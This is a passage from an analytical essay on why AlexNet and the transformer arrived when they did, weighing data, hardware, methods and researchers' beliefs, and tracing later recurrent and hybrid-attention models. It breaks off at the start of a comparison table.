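Schmidhuber writes that DanNet was twice as good as the human test subjects. This is true of the average subject, but the best one made only about 1.4 times as many errors as the networks.

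By one measure, this was a bigger win than AlexNet's. The best entry without a neural network made seven times as many errors as the winner, whereas the runner-up in the 2012 ImageNet challenge made only 1.7 times as many as AlexNet. But traffic signs are fairly easy to classify, because their designers chose shapes and colors that drivers can tell apart. Stallkamp and colleagues found it striking that even a linear classifier, which needs little computation, got more than 95% right. Researchers working on photographs of dogs and furniture could reasonably doubt that the result would carry over.

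The group soon came closer to the scale of ImageNet. In *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2012), Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber trained a network on 938,679 images of 3,755 handwritten Chinese characters, about three quarters as many images as in the ImageNet challenge and nearly four times as many categories. The network's error was 6.5%, compared with 10.01% for the best earlier method. Each pass through the data took 3.4 hours on a GPU, and they estimated that training without one would have taken more than a year. But the images were grayscale and only 48 by 48 pixels, and each of AlexNet's color inputs contained 65 times as many numbers.

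These networks used a version of tanh, distorted copies of the training images and averaging, without rectified units or dropout. Schmidhuber concludes that rectified units and dropout helped AlexNet but are not really required to win vision contests. That is true of the contests his group won, but Hinton's group had found that AlexNet's large fully connected layers overfitted badly on ImageNet without dropout. Nobody knows how DanNet would have done in the 2011 ImageNet challenge, since it had no deep learning entry that year.

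The audience probably mattered more than the differences in design. The traffic sign contest took place at a conference on neural networks, where fewer people needed convincing. Computer vision researchers regarded small datasets such as the MNIST digits as toys, and one skeptic had told Hinton that they would be persuaded only by results on the real-world datasets they used themselves. ImageNet was such a dataset. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton later wrote that mainstream computer vision had largely forsaken convolutional networks until 2012. Schmidhuber calls this misleading in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* and cites the traffic sign result. Both sides have a point, because convolutional networks could win contests while most computer vision researchers ignored them.

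Cireşan presented the group's results at the leading computer vision conference in June 2012, about four months before AlexNet won the ImageNet competition. The field had little time to respond, so one can't conclude that it would have kept ignoring the results.

### AlexNet on older machines

We can estimate how long AlexNet's training would have taken on 1990s computers. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) puts the training at 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations, close to the figure derived earlier from the network's layers. We are assuming speeds of roughly 4 × 10⁸ operations per second for a 1998 desktop computer and 10¹² for the fastest supercomputer of 1997. The difference between the two machines is so large that the exact speeds hardly matter.

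Desktop: 4.7 × 10¹⁷ / (4 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 37 years

Supercomputer: 4.7 × 10¹⁷ / 10¹² = 470,000 seconds, or about five and a half days

So the arithmetic was possible in 1997, but only for someone with one of the most expensive machines in the world. Both estimates assume the machine runs at full speed throughout. AlexNet used about 31% of its graphics cards' theoretical speed. At the same percentage of their own theoretical speeds, the supercomputer would have needed two and a half weeks and the desktop about 120 years.

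The main objection to this estimate is that it covers a single successful run, and finding the design took many unsuccessful ones. Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network. In practice his two cards did about 10¹² operations per second, as much as the supercomputer at full speed. Repeating his work in 1997 would have required the supercomputer for most of a year, or for about three years if it ran at 31% of full speed. Nobody would have given that much time on it to a student with an unpopular method, and ImageNet did not exist yet.

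Better methods could have made up for some of the missing computing power. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained 15 popular networks and found that the computation needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold. With those later methods, the 1998 desktop would have needed about ten months instead of 37 years. But researchers found those methods by experimenting on large networks, which required fast GPUs.

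### LeCun's 1989 network with later methods

Andrej Karpathy's rerun of LeCun's 1989 digit network gives some idea of how much old networks could have improved without better machines. The original training run took three days on a Sun workstation. In 2022 Karpathy's laptop needed about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times faster. The original digits appear to be lost, so he used the same number of MNIST digits, 7,291 for training and 2,007 for testing, shrunk to the same size. LeCun's group had reported a test error of 5.00%, and Karpathy's copy got 4.09%.

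He then added modern methods one after another. Each row in the table except the last two includes the changes above it.

| Version | Test error (%) | Wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's copy of the 1989 network | 4.09 | 82 |
| Loss based on probabilities, as in AlexNet | 4.38 | 87 |
| Newer optimizer (AdamW) | 3.59 | 72 |
| Training images shifted by up to one pixel | 2.19 | 43 |
| Dropout and rectified units | 1.59 | 32 |
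| Original methods with 50,000 training images | 2.74 | 54 |
| All the modern methods with 50,000 images | 1.25 | 24 |

The modern methods alone removed about 60% of the errors, and about seven times as much data alone removed a third. The most useful method was shifting the images, which is a simple way of imitating a larger dataset, so the comparison doesn't clearly show that better methods mattered more than data. Shifting them required no new mathematics and would have been easy to try in 1989. Replacing tanh with rectified units made little difference by itself, so Karpathy credits most of the improvement in the fourth step to dropout.

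Some of the smaller improvements could be luck, since a difference of five errors on 2,007 test digits is too small to be meaningful. Karpathy also watched the test error while choosing his changes, which tends to make the final result look a little too good. He already knew which methods had worked for other people, but someone in 1989 would have had to discover them, at three days per attempt. Training the final version on the original data would have taken nearly 12 days.

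The experiment also shows a limit to what faster hardware could have done for the old network. When Karpathy tried an Nvidia A100, a powerful GPU for data centers, training was slower than on the laptop. The network had fewer than 10,000 parameters and processed one image at a time, which most likely provided too little parallel work for the GPU. A GPU in 1989 would have been useful only to someone who also had a reason to build a much larger network. Karpathy thinks a time traveler to 1989 would soon have run out of improvements without a bigger computer.

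### Methods and computation after 2012

Erdil and Besiroglu tried to divide the credit for later progress on ImageNet between methods, computation and data. They collected results from 124 computer vision models and fitted a formula in which accuracy is approximately

P = σ(C) × σ(D),

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. C stands for effective computation. It rises with the logarithm of the number of training operations, but also with the year, because newer methods get more out of each operation. D does the same for the number of training images. A network needs both, because a low value of either σ(C) or σ(D) limits the product.

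The credit is hard to divide in a formula like this because the benefit of a larger dataset depends on how much computation is available. Erdil and Besiroglu start with the older network's year, computation and data, replace them with the newer network's one at a time, and record how much each replacement raises accuracy. They do this in all six orders and average the gains for each factor, which gives its Shapley value.

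By this measure, better methods account for 65% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50, a 2015 network, and computation for the other 35%. From AlexNet to ViT-e, a much larger recent network, methods account for 42%, computation for 44% and data for 15%. The estimated time for better methods to halve the computation needed for a given accuracy was about nine months, with a plausible range of 4 to 25 months.

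These figures suggest that methods and computation were about equally important after AlexNet, but they are little help in explaining what had delayed it. Data's share of the progress to ResNet-50 is zero because both networks trained on the same number of images, even though neither could have done without them. "Methods" in this model also includes anything else that improved over time with computation and data held fixed, such as faster GPU software.

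The trend cannot be extended backward either. If the computation required had also halved every nine months from 1998 to 2012, the methods of 1998 would have needed more than 400,000 times as much computation to match AlexNet. That is hard to believe, given how similar AlexNet's design is to that of the 1998 network. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that their formula may fail outside the range of their data, and that they could not tell whether progress was steady even within that range.

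### The case for data

The best-known argument that AI progress has mainly waited for data is *Datasets Over Algorithms*, a 2016 Edge essay by the computer scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross. For six famous advances, he compared the age of the main algorithm with the age of the main dataset.

| Advance | Algorithm published | Lag (years) | Dataset available | Lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level speech recognition, 1994 | 1984 | 10 | 1991 | 3 |
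| Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess, 1997 | 1983 | 14 | 1991 | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 1988 | 17 | 2005 | 0 |
| Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 1991 | 20 | 2010 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet on ImageNet, 2014 | 1989 | 25 | 2010 | 4 |
| DeepMind's Atari player, 2015 | 1992 | 23 | 2013 | 2 |
| Average | | 18.2 | | 2.7 |

Wissner-Gross infers that datasets may have been the limiting factor, and that the algorithms for future breakthroughs may already be published. AlexNet, which was not one of his cases, fits the pattern well. It won the 2012 ImageNet competition 23 years after LeCun's group trained its 1989 network and three years after the ImageNet dataset came out.

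His choice of cases weakens the inference. He took "the most publicized AI advances" of thirty years, so the list contains only successes. It leaves out datasets that were available for years without leading to a breakthrough, so it can't show how often a new dataset is followed by one. Publicity also favors advances with a clear score or a human opponent. Researchers often build a dataset to measure such a score, as with the Atari games, so the dataset will usually be recent whether or not it was the bottleneck.

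The lags also depend on which dates are chosen. Wissner-Gross says most of the systems used a "variant" of the algorithm, but he counts from the original. GoogLeNet was a variant of a 1989 method, but it was also a variant of AlexNet, which was then two years old. For Watson, he counts from the latest update of its documents, one year before the win. Counting from the launch of Wikipedia in 2001 would have given a lag of ten years.

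All six algorithms date from 1983 to 1992, while the advances are spread over 21 years, so the lag between algorithm and advance largely depends on when the advance happened. The lag averages about 14 years for the first three cases and 23 for the last three. The overall average of 18 years is therefore a poor guide for forecasting the lag for any other algorithm.

A more basic problem with blaming a delay on the youngest component is that the invention might have succeeded without it. AlexNet's youngest component was dropout, which Hinton's group had published three months before the contest, and AlexNet would probably still have won without it.

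The reasons ImageNet came so late strengthen the argument that a lack of data delayed the breakthrough. The dataset depended on web photographs, which were scarce in the early 2000s, and on Mechanical Turk, which was new. Someone could perhaps have built it two or three years earlier, but hardly in the 1990s. This explains why nobody had trained a network on a million photographs by then, but not why neural networks that read digits lost support even though they had enough data for their task.

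### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, blames the delay mostly on unsuitable processors. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), she uses the title phrase for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Her main example of a losing idea is neural networks, which lost for a long time because ordinary processors do too few calculations at once.

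Some researchers argued in essays from the early 1980s that neural networks needed massively parallel machines, and engineers built specialized hardware in the following decade. Hooker explains why this hardware failed. Many of the parallel machines were better suited to programs that reason with logical rules than to neural networks. The neural chips that did appear, such as an analog one in 1991, were expensive to revise and had no mass market to pay for the next version. The company behind the Connection Machine, a well-known parallel computer of 1985, went bankrupt after its military funding ran out. GPUs avoided this funding problem because video game players paid for their development.

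Hooker adds that software also affected which research ideas succeeded. AI researchers of the 1980s mostly used Lisp and Prolog, languages that suited logical rules but made neural networks cumbersome to write. Convenient software for neural networks became more common only after 2000.

Cireşan and colleagues say that processors became more than 60,000 times faster between 1991 and 2011, and that GPUs added another factor of 50 to 100. By these figures, a network that their GPU could train in one day would have taken a 1991 computer more than 8,000 years. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011) reports more than 10¹⁵ weight updates for each digit network. That many updates would take about a day and a half at the GPU's top rate of 7.5 × 10⁹ per second, and at least 11 weeks on an ordinary processor, which was more than 50 times slower.

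Hooker's explanation fits the dates well up to about 2007. She goes too far when she writes that it "simply wasn't possible" to train networks with multiple layers on ordinary processors, since LeCun's group had done so in 1989. The supercomputer estimate also suggests that the problem was the price of computation as much as the type of processor. Google showed the same thing in 2012, when it used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to detect cats. Hooker notes that a year later another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

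CUDA was available on cheap cards from 2007 on, so hardware explains less of the delay after that. The cards were still of little use without fast convolution code, which had to be written. Against the idea of a hardware lottery, *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can shape hardware as well as follow it, and recommends writing methods for new kinds of chip before they are widely available. Simard's group at Microsoft did roughly this when it trained networks with pixel shaders in 2005. GPUs thus came to suit neural networks partly by luck and partly through the work of people who had noticed the fit.

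The claim that neural networks won *because* they suited GPUs, not because they were better, is harder to test. One would have to know which method would have won if video games had led to a different kind of chip, and Hooker concedes that such alternatives are hard to model. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) cites AlexNet as a case where the hardware lottery sped up research by concentrating effort on a method that existing hardware could run. The lottery may also have slowed research on other methods that have since been forgotten.

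### What researchers believed

Many researchers thought neural networks were a dead end, which may have delayed the networks' return. In *Neurons spike back*, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) tell the history of AI as a contest between connectionists, who built neural networks that learn from examples, and symbolists, who wrote programs that reason with explicit rules. They say the symbolists long mocked and ostracized the connectionists. To trace each camp's influence, Cardon and colleagues counted citations to 106,278 connectionist publications and 65,522 symbolic ones.

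Citation counts can show when a camp was unpopular but not why, since scientists also stop citing methods that have stopped working. The conflict with the symbolists is a better explanation for the 1970s and 1980s than for the 2000s, when the methods that had displaced neural networks in image recognition, such as support vector machines, also learned from examples. Cardon and colleagues say the revival relied on massive data and growing computing power, so they do not treat attitudes as the whole explanation.

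The evidence of prejudice is more direct within computer vision. In a prologue added to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recall that the field's leading conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators around the time of AlexNet. The stated reason was that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Most researchers in the field believed that a person had to design such a system by hand, using a detailed understanding of the task, so a reviewer could reject a neural network however well it performed.

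Skepticism also slowed work on the other components. Reviewers rejected Li's grant applications for ImageNet. According to Understanding AI, the dataset got little attention in its first couple of years, and many people doubted CUDA when Nvidia announced it. So the three explanations are not fully separate. If neural networks had been popular in 2000, more people would have had a reason to collect images and write software for parallel chips.

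Still, beliefs changed quickly after the 2012 ImageNet result. At least five other teams entered convolutional networks in the 2013 competition. If prejudice had been the main obstacle, it would probably have lasted longer, with opponents finding reasons to dismiss the result. It seems more likely that most skeptics were judging by the evidence they had, which was unimpressive because datasets were small and machines were slow.

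More confidence in convolutional networks could have made the biggest difference between 2009 and 2012. A team that believed in them in 2009 would have had CUDA, 3.2 million labeled photographs and a graphics card on which Raina and colleagues had just trained a layer of 45 million weights. It would still have had to write fast convolution code, which took Krizhevsky about a year, and find a way to limit overfitting. A win in 2010 or 2011 therefore seems realistic, though perhaps by a smaller margin. A win much before 2008 would have required someone to collect the photographs earlier and pay for a far more expensive computer, for a method that few people expected to work.

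## Was the transformer put together in the same way?

The transformer is the network design behind most later language models. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Attention Is All You Need* as a system for translating sentences. Like AlexNet, it consisted largely of parts that other people had already published, but it left out the recurrent network, which most earlier translation networks had included.

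### Reading one word at a time

A recurrent network reads a sentence in order and keeps a running summary of it, the state:

hₜ = f(xₜ, hₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the current word, written as a list of numbers, and hₜ₋₁ is the state after the previous word. A common choice for f was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997 to counter vanishing gradients. An LSTM has gates, small layers that compute how much of the old state to keep and how much of the new word to add.

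This design is poorly suited to GPUs, which are fast only when they can run many calculations at once. The state h₅₀ depends on h₄₉, which depends on h₄₈, so a sentence of 50 words takes 50 steps no matter how many cores the chip has. Programmers can train on many sentences at the same time, but Vaswani and colleagues point out that memory limits how many long sentences can be processed together.

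Recurrent translators also had another kind of memory problem. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Sutskever (who had also worked on AlexNet), Vinyals and Le (2014) joined two LSTMs. The encoder turned the source sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers, and the decoder produced the translation from that list. *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014) describes a similar pair of networks, which scored phrases for an older kind of translation program. In both designs, the list was the same length for a five-word sentence as for a fifty-word one.

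Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this list was a bottleneck. They kept both recurrent networks but saved the encoder's state at every word. Before the decoder produces a word, a small extra network gives each saved state hⱼ a score eⱼ for its relevance to the next word. The scores become weights, and the decoder receives the weighted sum c:

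αⱼ = exp(eⱼ) / (exp(e₁) + exp(e₂) + …)

c = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + …

This mechanism is called attention. In one test sentence, the network translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne". It put most weight on "Area" when producing "zone", then moved back through the English phrase one word at a time. Nobody had labeled which words corresponded. The weights vary smoothly with the scores, so backpropagation can train the scoring network along with the rest of the network.

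Bahdanau and colleagues measured the benefit in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's short word sequences match those of a human translation. After training on English and French sentences of up to 50 words, their network scored 17.82 without attention and 26.75 with it. Without attention, the score dropped sharply on long sentences. This is good evidence that attention helped their network, but it doesn't show that a fixed-length list must fail. Sutskever and colleagues' network, which used deeper LSTMs and no attention, scored 34.8 on English–French translation, and they reported no difficulty with long sentences.

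### The attention formula

The transformer computes attention with a formula that needs no extra scoring network:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ)V

For each word, the network computes three lists of numbers (a query, a key and a value) by multiplying the word's own list by each of three matrices of learned weights. The matrices Q, K and V hold these lists, with one row per word. To compare a query with a key, the network multiplies their matching entries and adds up the products, which gives their dot product. Kᵀ is K with its rows and columns swapped, so QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key. dₖ is the number of entries in each query and key. Softmax, which AlexNet uses in its last layer, turns any set of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1.

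Suppose there is one query, 1, and two words, the first with key 1 and value 10 and the second with key 0 and value 0. Each list has a single entry, so dₖ = 1.

Scores: 1 × 1 / √1 = 1 and 1 × 0 / √1 = 0

Weights: e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) ≈ 0.73 and e⁰ / (e¹ + e⁰) ≈ 0.27

Output: 0.73 × 10 + 0.27 × 0 = 7.3

The output is close to the first word's value because that word's key matches the query better.

In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the same sentence, so each word's new representation mixes information from every word in the sentence. These representations can all be computed at once, mostly through matrix multiplications, which GPUs do well. During training, the decoder processes the whole correct translation at once, so it could simply copy the next word. To prevent this, the program sets the scores for all later words to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero.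 A trained transformer still writes its translation one piece at a time, so the parallelism helps only in training and in reading the input.

Vaswani and colleagues compare self-attention and recurrent layers on a sentence of n words, each represented by d numbers. The self-attention layer needs on the order of n² × d operations and the recurrent layer n × d². With 50 words and d = 512, these are about 1.3 million and 13 million. The recurrent layer also has to process the words in 50 successive steps, and information from the first word passes through 49 of them before it reaches the last word. In a self-attention layer, any two words are one step apart. With the same d, self-attention needs more operations than recurrence once a text exceeds 512 words, and nearly 200 times as many at 100,000 words.

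### The inherited parts

The table lists the main parts that Vaswani and colleagues took from earlier work, with dates from the works they cite.

| Part | Published | Function in the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder | 2014 | Separate the reading of the source sentence from the writing of the translation |
| Attention from decoder to encoder | 2014 | Gives each output word access to every input word |
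| Adam optimizer | 2014 | Adjusts the size of the training steps |
| Residual connections | 2015 | Make a network of many layers trainable |
| Subword units | 2015, from a compression method of 1994 | Split rare words into familiar pieces |
| Self-attention | 2016 | Relates the words of one sentence to each other |
| Layer normalization | 2016 | Keeps the neurons' totals in a steady range |

The transformer also used dropout and rectified linear units, both familiar from AlexNet.

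**Self-attention** had appeared in two different systems. Cheng, Dong and Lapata (2016), in *Long Short-Term Memory-Networks for Machine Reading*, built it into an LSTM, which let the network draw on a separate memory of each earlier word, though it still read one word at a time. Parikh, Täckström and colleagues (2016), in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*, used no recurrent network. Their system used attention to pair up words such as "cannot sleep" and "awake" in order to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It got 86.3% right, the same as the network of Cheng and colleagues, with 382,000 parameters instead of 3.4 million. Adding self-attention raised its accuracy to 86.8%.

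**Residual connections** solved a puzzle about deep networks. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained convolutional networks of 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet. The deeper one had a higher top-1 error, 28.54% against 27.94%, and it was worse even on its own training images, so overfitting was not the reason. In principle it should have been at least as good, since it could copy the 18 layers of the smaller network and let the other 16 pass their input on unchanged. Training failed to find such a solution. He and colleagues therefore added the input x of every pair of layers to the pair's output F(x):

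y = F(x) + x

The layers now only have to bring F(x) to zero to pass x on unchanged. The error of the 34-layer network fell to 25.03% with no extra parameters. A combination of such networks, with up to 152 layers, won the 2015 ImageNet challenge with a top-5 error of 3.57%.

The addition also gives the backward pass a path on which the slope is exactly 1, much like the connection Hochreiter had proposed in 1991. Kaiming He and his colleagues doubted that vanishing gradients caused the problem in their plain networks, because they had checked that the gradients were a healthy size. They also cite older shortcuts between layers and concurrent work on highway networks, whose shortcuts have gates like those of an LSTM.

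**Subword units** began as a way of compressing files. Philip Gage's 1994 method finds the most frequent pair of neighboring bytes, replaces it everywhere with an unused byte, and repeats. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, merged letters instead of bytes. From the words "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", their program learns the pieces "low" and "er", and can then represent "lower", which it has never seen. A translation program with a fixed list of whole words would treat "lower" as unknown. The transformer used a shared list of about 37,000 pieces for English and German.

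**Layer normalization and Adam** make training faster and more stable. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016) wanted a version of batch normalization for recurrent networks, where it was unclear how to apply the original. Their *Layer Normalization* averages over all the neurons in a layer for a single example, instead of over a batch. *Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014) replaced the single learning rate with steps that adapt to each parameter, based on running averages of its slope and squared slope.

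Layer normalization and attention both came from attempts to improve recurrent networks, and both proved useful in a design that had none.

### What was new

In a note on contributions, *Attention Is All You Need* credits Jakob Uszkoreit with the idea of replacing recurrent networks with self-attention. He had also worked on a direct predecessor, the system of Parikh and colleagues. But that system only sorted pairs of sentences into three classes, and its basic version ignored word order. From a sentence about horses pulling a carriage with people and a dog inside, it inferred that the horses ride in a carriage pulled by the dog, the kind of mistake a translation system must avoid.

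Other researchers were also removing recurrence. ConvS2S, a 2017 translation model by Jonas Gehring and others, used convolutional layers and attention instead. The transformer also dropped convolution, which left it without any of the parts that earlier networks had used to track word positions. Its builders therefore marked each word's position by adding a pattern of sines and cosines to the word's list of numbers.

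Noam Shazeer contributed two further new ideas. One was to use several attention heads. A single attention step produces one weighted average, which can blur information from different words. The transformer runs eight smaller attention steps in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values of 64 numbers instead of 512, and joins the results. This takes about as much computation as one full-size step. After training, the heads had different functions. In one example sentence, several linked the verb "making" to the words "more difficult", which came much later.

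Shazeer also proposed dividing the dot products by √dₖ. If the entries of a query and a key vary independently with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance dₖ. With 64 entries, its typical size is therefore √64 = 8. Softmax turns scores of 8 and 0 into weights of 0.9997 and 0.0003. A small change in the scores then has almost no effect on the weights, so the gradient nearly vanishes. Dividing by 8 reduces the scores to 1 and 0, which gives the weights of 0.73 and 0.27 from the earlier example, and training can still adjust those easily.

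### Results and ablations

Vaswani and colleagues trained a small and a large transformer on standard collections of translated sentences from 2014. They estimated the number of operations from the training time and the speed of the chips.

| System | English–German (BLEU) | English–French (BLEU) | Operations to train for German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's recurrent translator | 24.6 | 39.92 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
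| ConvS2S | 25.16 | 40.46 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Several ConvS2S networks together | 26.36 | 41.29 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Small transformer | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Large transformer | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The large transformer trained for 3.5 days on eight GPUs. This took about 15 times as many operations as AlexNet's two cards could have done in their whole run, even at full speed. Its BLEU score for French is 41.8 in the abstract and the table of results, but 41.0 in the body of the text. The small transformer trained for only 12 hours. For German, it beat the combined ConvS2S networks with less than a twentieth of their computation, but for French it did worse than all three older systems.

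The ablations started from the small network and measured English–German translation on a separate set of sentences.

| Version | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Small transformer, unchanged | 25.8 |
| One attention head instead of eight | 24.9 |
| 32 attention heads | 25.4 |
| Queries and keys of 16 numbers instead of 64 | 25.1 |
| Learned position markers instead of sines and cosines | 25.7 |
| No dropout | 24.6 |
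| Two layers in each half instead of six | 23.7 |

By this measure, using several heads added 0.9 points, somewhat less than dropout, which was already five years old. The choice of position pattern made almost no difference. Vaswani and colleagues report no run without the division by √dₖ, and they justify it only by their suspicion that large dot products cause tiny gradients. They also did not test a transformer with a recurrent network put back in and everything else unchanged, so the case for removing recurrence, their most important decision, depends on comparisons with other groups' systems, which differed from the transformer in many ways.

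### The fast weights of 1991

Schmidhuber holds that he described a kind of transformer in 1991. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) gives the technical argument. In an ordinary network, the weights stay fixed after training. Schmidhuber's early system had two networks, and the slow one kept changing the weights of the fast one as it read its input. In one version, the slow network produced two lists of numbers at each step. The system multiplied every number in one list by every number in the other and added the products to the fast weights.

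The link to attention becomes visible if one removes the softmax and the division by √dₖ. A query q then gives the output

v₁(k₁·q) + v₂(k₂·q) + …

Only multiplications and additions are left, so one can combine the values and keys before any query arrives:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …, output = Wq

W is a matrix of fast weights, and each new word adds one product to it. In the earlier example, W = 10 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 10, so the output for the query 1 is 10. With softmax the output was 7.3, because softmax gives every word some weight.

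This variant, linear attention, is equivalent to the fast weights of 1991, apart from details such as normalization, but the 2017 transformer did not use it. Removing the softmax changes what a network can remember. W has a fixed size, and Schlag and colleagues themselves show that with keys of 64 numbers it can hold at most 64 associations before they interfere with each other. The transformer keeps every key and value, so its memory grows with the text. Schmidhuber can fairly claim an early form of linear attention, but not the design that succeeded in 2017.

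There is also little sign that his work influenced the transformer. *Attention Is All You Need* cites the LSTM paper but none of the papers on fast weights. Similarly, there is little sign that Linnainmaa's thesis on backpropagation influenced the later work it anticipated.

Fast weights have had descendants since, because Schlag and colleagues also proposed an improvement. Suppose the memory returns 10 for the key 1, and a new word arrives with the same key and the value 4. Simple addition would make the memory return 14, a mixture of old and new. Their rule first looks up the stored value and then adds only a fraction β of the difference:

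new W = W + β(v − Wk)kᵀ

With β = 1, the memory now returns 4. This update adapts the delta rule that Widrow and Hoff published in 1960 for training single neurons.

### Was it necessary to drop recurrence?

The old recurrent networks were slow to train because of one detail in their design. The gates of an LSTM depend on the previous state, so each step has to wait for the one before. Feng, Tung and colleagues (2024), in *Were RNNs All We Needed?*, computed the gates from the current word alone. Each step then has the form vₜ = aₜvₜ₋₁ + bₜ, where the network knows every a and b in advance. Two such steps merge into one of the same form:

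v₂ = a₂(a₁v₀ + b₁) + b₂ = (a₂a₁)v₀ + (a₂b₁ + b₂)

A GPU can merge all neighboring pairs at once, then pairs of pairs, so the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the length of the sequence. On sequences of 512 words, a training step was 235 times faster than with an ordinary LSTM written in the same plain code.

The drawback of the simplification is that a single layer can no longer take earlier words into account when it sets its gates. On a task that required copying certain symbols and ignoring others, one layer of a simplified network got 37% right, but three layers got 99.5%. When predicting the works of Shakespeare letter by letter, two simplified networks reached losses of 1.548 and 1.555, against 1.547 for a transformer. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments were small because they had only older GPUs. Still, the merging method dates from 1990 and the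 LSTM from 1997, so somebody could have combined them well before 2017, and recurrent networks might then have looked less like a dead end.

Much larger experiments since then have used hybrids, with full attention in some layers and a recurrent form of linear attention in the rest. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) made one of the cleanest comparisons in *Olmo Hybrid*. They replaced three quarters of the attention layers in Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter transformer, with Gated DeltaNet, a version of the rule from Schlag and colleagues in which old memories also fade. The hybrid reached the same score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with 49% less training text. For a text of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), each recurrent layer needed about 1 megabyte of memory, compared with 128 megabytes for a full-attention layer.

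The comparison has limits. The layers that Merrill and colleagues replaced each covered only the last 4,096 tokens, so they were not full attention. Their headline gain of 14 points on a test with very long texts also came partly from a new way of handling positions, and with the old way the hybrid led by 6 points.

By the time of that study, hybrids had moved beyond experiments. In *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models*, Rasymas (2026) counts Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8, two Chinese models with downloadable weights, among the hybrids that use Gated DeltaNet. The largest hybrid is Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*, it uses full attention only in every fourth layer up to layer 92, and in layer 93. The other layers use Kimi Delta Attention, another form of the delta rule. *Kimi K3 reveals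 how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that the model scored just below the best closed models of July 2026 on many benchmarks.

Kimi K3 changes other parts of the 2017 design as well. Raschka (2026) observes in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that it has no position markers. A network with recurrent layers may not need them, because those layers already process words in order. Kimi K3 also replaces plain residual connections with a version that uses attention to combine information from different depths of the network.

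Nobody has shown that full attention can be removed entirely. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey, reports that linear attention can be weak at picking out one exact word, which has limited its use in products. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that in hybrids, full attention retrieves information from the text and the linear layers help build the query for it. Theory does not settle the matter, because the results concern different problems. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) proves that on one type of problem, even exponentially many linear layers add very little to a few layers of full attention. Merrill and colleagues prove that hybrids can solve some problems related to running computer code that neither kind of layer can solve alone.

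Moudgil, Huang and colleagues (2026) make the best recent case for doing without attention in *Attention to Mamba*. They trained a network without attention layers to imitate a transformer with a billion parameters. The new network's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 14.01, against 13.86 for the transformer, though it fell further behind on some tasks. But this method needs a trained transformer to start from.

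Removing recurrence was not necessary in the long run, although models still seem to need some full attention. In 2017, however, removing it was a quick way to exploit the chips that researchers had, which the recurrent networks in common use could not do.

### Differences from 2012

Most of the transformer's parts were between one and three years old, whereas AlexNet's basic design was 23 years old when it won. The compression method behind the transformer's subword units was also 23 years old, but researchers had used it in neural translation for only two. The view that a breakthrough's components are available long beforehand does not fit the transformer well, because the paper on layer normalization appeared less than a year before *Attention Is All You Need*.

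The transformer needed no new dataset, since its designers trained it on the same translated sentences as their rivals. They used GPUs that anyone could buy. In 2012, GPUs had finally become fast enough to run an old kind of network at a useful size. Five years later, the transformer's designers changed the network to suit the GPUs that already existed.

The decisive step in creating the transformer was partly to remove a component, whereas most accounts of invention as recombination, including Arthur's, describe inventors joining components together. Attention and the LSTM were both available in 2016, and published results mostly showed them working well together. Researchers had to run an experiment to find out that a translation model worked better without the LSTM.

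## Which later advances fit the pattern, and which do not?

Most well-known AI advances since 2012 combine older parts, as AlexNet and the transformer did. They differ in how old the parts were, what the builders added, and which input had just become cheap enough to use in large amounts. The table compares the Go-playing program AlphaGo, the chatbot ChatGPT, the reasoning models that followed it, and the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

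| Advance | Main older parts, with their age at the time | What the builders added | Newly affordable input |
|---|---|---|---|
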